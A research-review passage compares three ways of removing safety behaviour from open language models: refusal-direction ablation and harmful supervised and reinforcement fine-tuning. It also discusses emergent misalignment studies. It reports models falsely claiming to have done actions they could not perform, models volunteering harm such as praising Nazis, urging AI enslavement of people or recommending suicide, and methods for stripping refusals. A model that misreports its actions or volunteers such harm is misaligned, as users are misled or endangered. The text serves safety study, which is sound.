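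A paragraph of instructions made the ablated models' answers less harmful, even though these models had lost the direction that normally produces refusals. Either the ablation left some refusal behind, as it often does, or a model can decline by following an explicit instruction without using that direction. Either way, experimenters can treat the baseline as a model without refusals only under the prompts they tested. Two studies using identical ablated models may see quite different behaviour if one uses a bare prompt and the other uses instructions that mention safety.

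Liu and colleagues saw a related contrast in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Before harmful training, these models used the reasoning to weigh ethical concerns. After supervised training the reasoning was empty, and after reinforcement learning the models used it to work out how to answer the harmful request more effectively. A model can apparently keep the ability to judge harm but stop using it unless prompted, though Liu and colleagues tested different models from the ones Kabir and Tiganj asked to audit requests.

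### Made-up species and medicines

Harmful training stands out most on the false acceptance rate, a measure of hallucination that is unrelated to harm. It comes from a test in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) that asks models about things that do not exist, and it is the share of answers that treat the invented thing as real. The researchers recombined words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, checked that the results were not in databases of real names, and asked questions such as what the model could say about the animal "Penapis lusitanica". In a good answer, the model says it doesn't know of any such animal.

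Kabir and Tiganj measured false acceptance in all their models:

| Model | Original | Ablated | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.608 | 0.755 | 0.968 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0.983 | 0.970 |

The starting values are credible because Bang and colleagues found rates of 64.5% and 19.8% for the same two models before any modification. The automatic judge that decides whether an answer accepts the invented name agreed with human raters about 95% of the time.

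In Llama, both kinds of harmful training raised false acceptance from 16% to at least 97%. Ablation did not raise it, so losing refusals explains none of the rise. The supervised model's rate was 85.8 percentage points higher than the ablated model's. In Qwen, the supervised model's rate was 36.0 points higher than the original's, and ablation alone produced 14.7 points of that rise, about two fifths. A researcher who compared the supervised Qwen only with the original would have attributed the whole rise to the harmful data.

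In Llama, declining a request because it is harmful and declining for lack of knowledge look similar but don't depend on the same direction. When Bang and colleagues gave the original Llama model short questions with answers in Wikipedia, it responded to 83% of them with "I don't know" or something similar, compared with 14% for Qwen. Llama's low false acceptance rate therefore comes partly from a general tendency not to answer, which survived ablation. The two kinds of declining may overlap more in Qwen.

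After reinforcement learning, the models also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of carrying out. Kabir and Tiganj call this capability-blind compliance. For example, a model asked to send an email might report that it had sent one despite having no access to email.

Training a model always to comply could explain the rise in false acceptance, even without harmful content. In supervised training, every example ends with an answer that supplies what the request asked for. In reinforcement learning, the judge rewards full compliance and never rewards "I don't know". Both procedures teach a model always to provide an answer, and the habit could carry over to questions with no true answer. A study cited by Bang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can also encourage hallucination, but this would not explain the reinforcement-learned models, which had no new facts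 to learn. To separate the effect of harmful content from that of constant compliance, an experimenter could train a model on 64 harmless requests, each paired with a compliant answer. If its false acceptance rate also approached 100%, the rise would be a result of one-sided training of any kind. Neither Halloran's experiment nor Kabir and Tiganj's comparison of the three routes includes this benign control.

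They did show that the habit can be separated from harmful compliance. A further round of reinforcement learning, aimed at false acceptance, reduced it substantially without restoring the model's refusals or lowering its general ability. So a high rate may suggest that a compliant model has been through this kind of training, but a low rate doesn't rule that out, because later training may have removed the habit.

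False acceptance also makes volunteered harm harder to identify. Some of the invented names in the test are medicines, and a model that describes a nonexistent drug in confident detail, perhaps with a dose, gives dangerous medical misinformation in reply to an innocent question. A grader could reasonably count this as harm the user did not ask for, although it would come from the same tendency that makes the model describe a nonexistent beetle.

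### What personality questionnaires can show

Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models two personality questionnaires designed for people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements about Machiavellianism (manipulation and cynicism), narcissism and psychopathy. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Kabir and Tiganj treat the results as descriptions of how a model answers standard prompts and do not claim that it has a personality.

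If harmful training gives a model a malicious character, the model might agree with cynical or callous statements, and an ablated model should not share that character. Using the questionnaires to test this has three difficulties, and the plainest is that the scores are unstable. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on the same two questionnaires, including the original versions of the Qwen and Llama models discussed here. Changing only the order of the statements could shift the scores a good deal, even though each model always chose its most probable answer. The typical spread in the answer to a single statement was above 0.3 points on the five-point scale in the largest models, and smaller models were less consistent.

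Averaging over the nine statements for each Dark Triad trait removes some of this noise. If the errors were independent, a spread of 0.3 per statement would shrink to 0.3/√9 = 0.1 for the trait. But reordering the questions may shift several related answers in the same direction, and then averaging helps less. To show that an ablated model differs from a fine-tuned one, an experimenter would need to test both with many question orders and find a difference clearly larger than reordering alone produces.

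Even a stable score may not predict what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 chat models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, but small Llama and Qwen models did no better than chance.

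In one of their experiments, prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores, but the models gave in to users no more than before. This result is especially relevant to claims about a harmful persona, because training could have a similar effect. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers might endorse statements about manipulation because its way of talking has changed, but still not manipulate anyone.

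The third difficulty is that the questions may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, point out that researchers developed and validated personality inventories for humans. Tosato and colleagues tried to make the statements more suitable for models, for example by replacing one about being depressed with "Focuses on negative aspects". The adapted versions were just as unstable, and no one has validated them for language models either.

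These scores could also change without the model taking on a new character. Han and colleagues found that chat models describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the same models before chat training. Fine-tuning that weakens this training might partly reverse the change, so the model would score as colder and more anxious. Ablation could also affect the scores, since it makes models more willing to report inner states that they normally deny. Tosato and colleagues suggest that variability in the answers, separate from the average score, might be a warning sign, because prompts that gave models a disturbed persona tended to make their answers more variable. However, this evidence comes from prompted personas, and a damaged model would also answer inconsistently.

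In studies of harmful fine-tuning, a shift in a model's questionnaire profile is at most a reason to examine its behaviour, because the shift alone does not show whether the model's character has changed or only its manner of speaking.

### No common mark of harmful training

The two trained routes differ from each other about as much as either differs from ablation. Supervised training did the most damage to general ability and harm recognition. Reinforcement learning largely preserved both, and in these respects its models look more like the ablated Llama than like the supervised models. In this study, what harmful fine-tuning adds beyond ablation therefore depends on the training route. The supervised Llama scores 74.6 points lower in arithmetic than its ablated counterpart, while the reinforcement-learned models show no comparable loss.

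False acceptance is the only one of these measures on which the two trained routes clearly agree and clearly differ from ablation in both model families. It comes closest to being a shared sign of the trained routes, but it may well result from learning to always answer rather than from the harmful content in the training data, and further training can remove it.

Kabir and Tiganj also looked at how far the effects of reinforcement learning spread. They trained models on a few requests from one category, such as deception or violence, and tested them on 16 categories. The average harmfulness score was about 4.6, and scores were only slightly higher for the category used in training. A model trained on privacy violations was the main exception. All the test requests were harmful, so the results show that harmful compliance spread across categories. An ablated model also complies across categories,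 without training on any of them. Testing for emergent misalignment would require ordinary questions, to see whether these models also volunteer harm.

These results come from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and larger models may react differently. Kabir and Tiganj also did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Small differences, such as the 1.9 points in valid answers between the ablated and supervised Qwen models or Llama's slight fall in false acceptance after ablation, could easily reverse in a second run. A jump from 16% to 98% is far less likely to be due to the seed, but a single collapse in arithmetic might be, since a training run can go badly wrong.

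They also did not match the strength of the training. The two trained routes used the same requests but differed in how far and how fast they moved the weights, and equal harmfulness scores do not correct for that. Once a model is near the top of the scale, more training can't raise its score much further, but it can keep eroding other abilities. The supervised Llama may have been trained for longer, or more aggressively, than compliance required. Liu and colleagues' milder losses on the same model make this plausible. A fairer comparison would stop each route as soon as it reached the same level of compliance, repeat it with several seeds, and then measure what else had changed.

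## What each route changes inside the model

Two models may comply with the same harmful requests for different internal reasons, so Kabir and Tiganj also compared the activations of their ablated models with those of models trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning. All of these models complied at close to the maximum rate. If harmful training only switched off refusals, the trained models' activations should be much like those of the ablated models.

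### How far each model moved

Kabir and Tiganj gave each altered model and its original the same 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and compared the activations layer by layer with two measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different the activations are for each pair of prompts within each model (128 prompts make 8,128 pairs), then how closely the two models' lists of differences match. Both measures depend on where the prompts' activations lie relative to one another, so two models can score as alike even if they encode the same distinctions along different directions.

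In both model families, supervised fine-tuning changed this arrangement the most on harmful prompts, and reinforcement learning changed it the least. The effect of ablation depended on the family. The models trained with reinforcement learning were more similar to the ablated models than the supervised fine-tuned models were.

This ordering may partly reflect unequal training strength, since the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was a hundred times higher than for reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj explain that stopping the supervised training early left the models noticeably less compliant than those trained with reinforcement learning, and that the extra training needed to match their compliance did further damage.

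A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its distance from the original is small. The reinforcement-learned models stayed closest to their originals and still complied with nearly every request. A score that summarizes thousands of dimensions may hardly change when a model differs in the few that determine whether it refuses.

Kabir and Tiganj also compared models that had each been trained with reinforcement learning on a single category of harm. These models closely resembled one another, which the researchers interpret as convergence on a shared unsafe state. But models that have all moved only slightly from the same starting point will also resemble one another. Convergence would mean they are closer to each other than to the original model.

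### Putting the refusal direction back

A more direct test restores the original refusal signal and checks whether refusals return. For each harmful request, it has four steps:

1. Run the original model and measure how far its activation at a chosen layer extends along the refusal direction r. Call this amount c₀.
2. Run the altered model on the same request and measure the corresponding amount, c.
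3. Add the difference to the altered model's activation x, multiplied by a strength λ: x' = x + λ(c₀ − c)r.
4. Let the altered model continue from x' and see whether it refuses.

Setting λ = 1 makes the component along r equal to the original model's and leaves everything orthogonal to r unchanged. Kabir and Tiganj tried various layers and strengths and reported the best result for each model. They also tested random directions to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

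In both Qwen and Llama, refusals returned strongly in the ablated models, partly in the models trained with reinforcement learning, and hardly at all in the supervised ones.

The result for the ablated models is almost guaranteed, as the earlier two-dimensional example shows. In that example, r was (0.6, 0.8), and ablation changed the activation from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). The original activation extends 2.0 units along r and the ablated one extends 0, so the repair adds 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly what ablation removed, and restores (2, 1). In a real model the match is less exact because ablation also affects the other layers, but the repair's success still mainly confirms that ablation did little else to prevent refusals.

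Now suppose training has moved the same activation to (−0.5, 1), which extends 0.5 units along r. The repair adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) and gives (0.4, 2.2). This activation extends 2.0 units along r, like the original, but is still far from (2, 1). The procedure does not determine whether the model will now refuse, so the results for trained models are informative.

The supervised models kept complying even at the best layer and strength, so a missing signal can't be the whole reason they comply. Their later layers may no longer turn the signal into a refusal, or they may respond to a different direction than before. Repeating the test with a new refusal direction computed from the supervised model would help distinguish these two explanations.

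Kabir and Tiganj measured the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original refusal direction. Ablation nearly eliminated this gap, while reinforcement learning preserved much more of it than supervised fine-tuning did. The reinforcement-learned models complied with harmful prompts even though they still distinguished them from harmless ones, and restoring the full gap brought back only some refusals. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reinforcement learning left most of the gap in place and changed how it affects behaviour.

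The repair adds an amount that comes from the original model's reaction to the same request. The test therefore shows only whether the altered model can still refuse when given that signal. A restored refusal doesn't show that the altered model detected the harm itself.

### Judging harm and declining to help

An ablated model is a good baseline only if judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate processes in the model, so that ablation can remove the refusal and leave the judgement intact.

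In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) present evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The most useful cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer lay near other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request lay near harmless requests that it answered.

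Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a forum post that the grouping alone is inconclusive. The activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, and the model might be misjudging whether the requests it handles wrongly are harmful.

To get causal evidence, they computed a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but at the last token of the request. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction does, so they needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Here a word of agreement means that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

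| Request | Unmodified answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

They infer from examples like the cake that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The bomb example makes this less certain. Adding the direction there changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", though the model is unlikely to have started considering a bomb harmless. The direction probably promotes words of refusal, including "no", whatever the question. If so, the model would say "No" about the cake even if its judgement had changed. The experiment still shows that the directions have different effects, which matters more for the baseline. Kabir and Tiganj's audit of harm recognition should avoid this problem because the models answered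 with labels such as letters.

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions was about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Removing the refusal direction would therefore shorten the harmfulness direction by only about 0.5%, since √(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. If the similarity were 0.6, the reduction would be 20%.

However, *HARC* (2026) measured the overlap in the same Llama and Qwen models that Kabir and Tiganj used and found that it varies from layer to layer. In Llama, the directions differ most in the late layers. Removing the refusal direction throughout the network could therefore remove more of the harmfulness signal in some layers than in others. Such differences might explain why ablation lowered harm recognition in Qwen but hardly affected it in Llama.

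Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness, whereas harm recognition collapsed in Kabir and Tiganj's supervised models. The two results may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues examined activations while the model was reading the request, and Kabir and Tiganj measured the ratings their models gave afterwards. The signal could be present during reading but have no effect on the later rating.

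### Two fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2

An experiment from a month before the original ablation paper points to that explanation. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways. One version learned from ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other from ten examples that gave it a new identity and taught it to start each answer by introducing itself. The researchers picked versions with similar harmfulness scores, about 4.5 out of 5 compared with nearly 1 for the original model, so this was an early comparison at matched compliance.

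They took the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original model and tested how well it separated them in the fine-tuned models. In the original, it worked well from about the 14th layer to the last. The results were almost the same in the model with a new identity. In the model trained on harmful answers, it worked well in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped sharply after the 19th.

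If the signal of harm is present halfway through the network and fades before the end, a probe in the middle layers will find it even though the model's answers no longer reflect it. This would reconcile Zhao and colleagues' finding with Kabir and Tiganj's. It might also explain why restoring the refusal direction had so little effect in the supervised models. Leong and colleagues had warned that the upper layers of a fine-tuned model tend to override signals added earlier. But their probe came from the original model, so the drop could also mean the signal had moved to another direction. They also tested only one model.

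An intact signal of harm did not make refusals easier to restore. When Leong and colleagues forced both models to begin their answers with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, they still produced unsafe content, though about half as often as without the forced opening. The model with the new identity, whose harm signal looked normal, generally did worse.

### Where harmful answers come from

The refusal direction helps explain why a model declines a request, but not how it writes a harmful answer when it complies. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026) looked for individual weights that a model needs to write such answers.

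The researchers first collected harmful answers from a copy of each model whose refusals they had removed. They then gave every weight w a score:

score = w × (∂L/∂w)

L is the loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, which changes the loss by roughly minus the score. For a weight of 0.2 and a rate of −0.5, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1. A weight with a strongly negative score therefore helps produce harmful answers. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that were also important for harmless instructions.

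Deleting five to ten weights per million had a large effect. In the hardest test, the researchers also disabled refusals and made each answer start as if the model were already complying. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest reduction they achieved without lowering the model's score on trivia questions by more than 5 percentage points.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Reduction |
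|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B, no explicit safety training | 0.66 | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised training | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 0.64 | 83.1% |

Preference training teaches a model to favor good answers over bad ones. The two OLMo rows suggest that this stage, or something that accompanies it, makes the ability to produce harmful output easier to separate from other abilities. The researchers say only a more controlled experiment could establish the cause.

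The reductions in the table are for requests from the same collection that the researchers used to find the weights. On a separate collection, with refusals disabled and answers started in the same way, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruned models that could not refuse often produced broken or repetitive text, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model gave a sensible harmless answer.

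The weights affect many kinds of harm. Deleting the ones identified from malware answers alone also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, while deleting random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, but slightly less well than before. Llama still flagged all the harmful requests, but it also flagged 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2%.

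Refusal was much easier to localize than harmful answers. Deleting the refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as deleting them throughout the model, but no comparably narrow band of layers was enough for harmful answers. The researchers therefore describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact.

### What the ablated model keeps

On this account, ablation stops the model from refusing but doesn't change the weights that produce harmful answers. An ablated model can then answer a harmful request competently without having been shown a harmful answer, because the original model already had the ability. A model's competent answers to harmful requests are therefore not evidence of harmful training.

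Harmful fine-tuning can change both parts. When the researchers fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful examples, the ability to give harmful answers largely returned, although some answers had the right format but little usable content. In an unpruned model, the same kind of training might strengthen the existing ability. The difference between a fine-tuned and an ablated model on harmful requests could therefore reflect a stronger ability as well as any change in disposition.

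Removing refusal sometimes impaired the models' judgement of harm in this study. After the researchers deleted refusal weights, Qwen2.5-14B recognized 63% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and Llama wrongly flagged 39% of harmless ones. They deleted individual weights instead of a direction, so a model with the refusal direction removed may not share these faults. But Kabir and Tiganj found a similar drop after ablation in a smaller Qwen model.

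To study emergent misalignment, the researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice, and used the resulting answers to find the weights involved. They then deleted those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice just as well, but gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions. Deleting weights found with one kind of advice often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by another. Deleting the weights for harmful compliance reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less.

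Complying with harmful requests and volunteering harm therefore seem to depend on largely different weights. An ablated model inherits both sets from the original. The weights for harmful compliance can take effect as soon as refusals are gone, but the weights behind emergent misalignment appear to matter only after narrow harmful training. If that is right, an ablated model should comply with harmful requests without volunteering much harm elsewhere.

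In their forum post, Zhao and colleagues suggest a different link between refusal and emergent misalignment. They found that harmfulness directions vary by type of harm while refusal directions are more uniform, so fine-tuning that weakens refusal for one type could weaken it for all. This could explain why harmful compliance spreads from one category to another, but it explains less well why a model would give harmful advice when asked a question that no model refuses.

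Kabir and Tiganj caution that their similarity scores and repair test are "descriptive and partly oracle-based diagnostics", which do not establish whether a model's safety knowledge survived or was destroyed. The repair test is oracle-based because it takes the correct signal for every request from the original model, so even a complete recovery would not amount to a practical repair. The test's failure in the supervised models is also hard to interpret, because those models may still represent harm in a form that a single direction from the original model cannot capture.

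## Harm volunteered on ordinary questions, and the jailbroken control

Before the pruning experiments, a February 2025 study distinguished complying with harmful requests from volunteering harm. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. To test whether the model had only lost its refusals, they compared it with a jailbroken control, a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

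### Insecure code and eight questions

The training data consisted of about 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans (2025) describes the users as novices with very simple requests. The answers never mention the flaw, so a user might well run the code.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled its responses randomly because it gave harmful answers only some of the time. These harmful answers included dangerous advice without a warning, admiration for Nazis and claims that AIs should enslave people.

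Under the thresholds given earlier, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, both out of 100. An answer with an alignment score of 10 and a coherence score of 40 doesn't count because it is too confused. One with an alignment score of 35 doesn't count either, however coherent it is, although the judge rated it fairly badly.

The main comparison used eight questions and three control models:

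| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Flawed code, with the flaw undisclosed | Some of the time |
| Secure code | Code without the flaws | Practically none |
| Educational | Flawed code that the user asked for, with a reason | Practically none |
| Jailbroken | Mostly benign answers, plus some compliance with harmful requests | Practically none |

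The secure-code model shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect, and the educational model shows that flawed code isn't enough either. In a forum discussion of *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, one of the original authors called these two the most important comparisons. The author also noted that all the fine-tuned models, including the secure-code one, were less coherent than the original GPT-4o. Some loss of coherence therefore doesn't by itself make a model volunteer harm.

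### A difference in both directions

The jailbroken control is most useful for studying refusals. According to Evans, the insecure-code model "mostly refuses harmful requests", while the jailbroken control accepts them more often. On ordinary questions, only the insecure-code model gives harmful answers at more than a trivial rate.

The jailbroken control accepts more harmful requests than the insecure-code model but volunteers less harm. The extent to which fine-tuning weakened each model's safety training cannot by itself explain this difference, if more weakening makes a model both accept more harmful requests and volunteer more harm. The control's higher acceptance rate would then mean that its safety training was weakened more, so it should volunteer at least as much harm as the insecure-code model.

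The two differences together rule out the single-cause account, though they don't identify what else changed in the insecure-code model. Either difference alone would fit that account. The model could have volunteered more harm because its safety training had worn down further, or accepted fewer harmful requests because its fine-tuning was too weak to change much.

This model also comes close to the hard-to-make model that the baseline design needed, one with harmful training and most of its refusals intact. It still refuses most harmful requests, so a general loss of refusals is unlikely to explain its harmful answers.

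Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar pattern with different data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and asked it the eight questions, taking 50 answers to each. Harmful answers became much more common. But they saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that Halloran also used. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to benign questions and leaves answers to harmful ones largely unchanged. Their experiment had no jailbroken control, so it reproduces only one side of the original contrast.

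Such training may remove refusals in some models. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that training Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code made it give more harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests. They call this emergent misalignment, but the score can't distinguish volunteered harm from lost refusals.

The blogger yongzx explains in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* that the original team also used tests beyond the eight questions, including TruthfulQA and Machiavelli, which tests whether a model behaves unethically to earn rewards. The insecure-code model did worse than the jailbroken control on these too. The TruthfulQA result is harder to attribute to harmful training, because Arditi and colleagues found that ablation alone lowers scores on that test.

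### The control also learned from harmless answers

The jailbroken control lost its refusals through training, not ablation. Its training data contained 98% benign answers and 2% answers that complied with harmful requests, the same proportions as in Halloran's jailbreak-tuned models. This training could also have changed its answers to ordinary questions.

The control's exposure to harmful answers makes the result more convincing only if the rest of its training data had no effect. In that case, if a model that has seen harmful answers doesn't volunteer harm, a model that has seen none should be even less likely to. But the control saw 49 benign answers for every harmful one, and these may have taught it to answer ordinary questions harmlessly.

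*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 200 benign examples completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. It also reports that, when a dataset mixed correct and incorrect answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. So the jailbroken control may have volunteered no harm because 2% was too small a share of harmful examples, or because the benign answers cancelled an effect that losing refusals would otherwise have had.

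If the effects of lost refusals (r), benign training (b) and harmful examples (h) add up, the jailbroken control's rate of harmful answers to ordinary questions is

J = O + r + b + h

The original model O and the control J both score close to zero, so r + b + h is also close to zero. This could mean that all three effects are negligible, or that b is negative and offsets a positive r or h. An ablated model equals O + r, so its score would give r directly.

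Adding ablation to the original experiment gives four models:

| | Refusals largely intact | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful training | Original: practically no volunteered harm | Ablated: unknown |
| Trained on insecure code | Volunteers harm some of the time | Trained, then ablated: unknown |

The upper right cell would show whether losing refusals is enough to make a model volunteer harm. The lower right cell would show whether losing refusals adds to the effect of insecure code, for example by removing caution that had prevented some harmful answers.

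### Nobody has published the decisive measurement

No published study appears to have asked ablated models these or similar questions and reported how often they volunteer harm. Given the jailbroken control and the pruning experiments, it is reasonable to predict that they would rarely do so, but this is untested.

Some studies come close to measuring volunteered harm in models with the refusal direction removed. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) compared removing the direction with several kinds of fine-tuning on the same 60 prompts. Removing it during inference raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%. Twenty of the prompts were ordinary, harmless tasks, where volunteered harm would appear, but they scored those answers only for quality and measured unsafe compliance on ten requests for misuse. Fafuła tested ablated models on a task with nothing to refuse, but didn't measure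 harm.

Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, the closest model to an ablated one that has been given such questions. OpenAI made it without safety training, by filtering refusals out of its data and then rewarding it for answering every query. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions from the original team's larger collection and a stricter grader. Before any training on bad advice, the helpful-only model had a misalignment score of 7%. In about half of the misaligned answers, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked a benign question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

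That 7% can't substitute for an ablated model's rate. The helpful-only model had learned to give cruel insults and instructions for self-harm when asked, and Wang and colleagues think it generalized this behavior to questions that didn't ask for it. If so, the 7% comes at least partly from what the model was trained to say. Testing an ablated version of the ordinary GPT-4o would separate the effect of that training from the effect of removing refusals, but only OpenAI has the weights needed to make one.

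Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the safety-trained and helpful-only versions on bad advice. Both became misaligned to a similar degree, so starting without refusals made little difference. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The training method may therefore affect whether the effects of lost refusals and harmful training simply add up.

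### What a single rate leaves out

Even if someone tested an ablated model on the eight questions, a low rate wouldn't prove that it behaved like the original. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that divides emergent misalignment into eight behaviours:

- Abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On these, a refusal counts as a good answer.
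- Deception, discrimination, hallucination, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The judge compares these answers with a reference or a known fact, and refusals don't count.

The benchmark has 3,202 test items. For each behaviour, it compares the rate before fine-tuning, r₀, with the rate afterwards, r₁, and divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

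A rise from 0% to 20% gives Δ = 0.2. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from its starting rate to 100%. This scaling matters for deception because the unmodified models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of scored answers.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on both EMERGE and the original eight questions. The two measures gave mostly similar results for how much behaviour had changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but much less similar results for which behaviours had changed. When two models had identical rates on the eight questions, their largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what the choice of test items would produce by chance.

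Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that the training did nothing. An ablated model could also pass the questions and still have changed in ways they don't detect.

That zero also shows how much the original effect depends on the model and the training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models on insecure code lowered their alignment scores on the same questions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, produced 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were trained on the same data.

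The original eight questions are neutral, but many of EMERGE's are designed to elicit a particular harmful behaviour, such as writing malware. A model that had only lost its refusals could therefore do worse on the four behaviours where refusing is a good answer, even if it never volunteered harm.

Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, for 12 of the 13 datasets. These controls hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the test questions alone, or fine-tuning in general, caused the shifts in the models trained on harmful answers. Training on harmful answers might still weaken refusals where training on harmless ones does not. Weaker refusals are probably not the main explanation, since no model's average refusal rate changed by more than 6.3 percentage points. But an average over 13 datasets can hide a large drop after training on one of them.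 Testing a model with the refusal direction removed would show directly how much each behaviour changes when refusals disappear.

### Harm that stays on the training subject

One of the eight questions is from someone who wants money quickly, as in the earlier example of risky financial advice. Suppose a model trained on such advice gives a harmful answer to this question 80% of the time and never to the other seven. Its overall rate of harmful answers would be 80% / 8 = 10%, which looks like emergent misalignment.

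Leaving out questions on the training subject solves only part of the problem, because a model can still give harmful content on that subject when asked about something else. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice might suggest misusing a medicine to someone who says they are bored. Domingues and colleagues therefore define emergent misalignment as requiring both the prompt and the harmful content to fall outside the training subject.

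EMERGE sorts every test prompt into one of 15 subjects and removes those whose subject matches the training data, so a model trained on insecure code isn't tested on requests for malware. If fewer than 100 prompts remain for a behaviour, the benchmark drops that behaviour for that dataset. Because the filter works on prompts, it can't catch the medical answer to the bored user, which someone would have to identify from the answer itself.

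Such errors would bias a comparison with an ablated model by raising only the fine-tuned model's score. The ablated model was not fine-tuned on a particular subject, so it has no such training material to repeat. The difference between the scores would therefore overstate the fine-tuned model's general tendency to do harm.

The opposite problem arises when a question already invites harm, as some of Wang and colleagues' 44 questions do. These ask about unethical advice and dangerous activities, such as whether someone can go scuba diving without training. The original model might answer with a warning that an ablated model leaves out. The ablated model would then be less cautious on a risky question, which is different from bringing up danger in a conversation about boredom. Reporting the rate for each question would distinguish the two.

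### Confused answers and wrong ones

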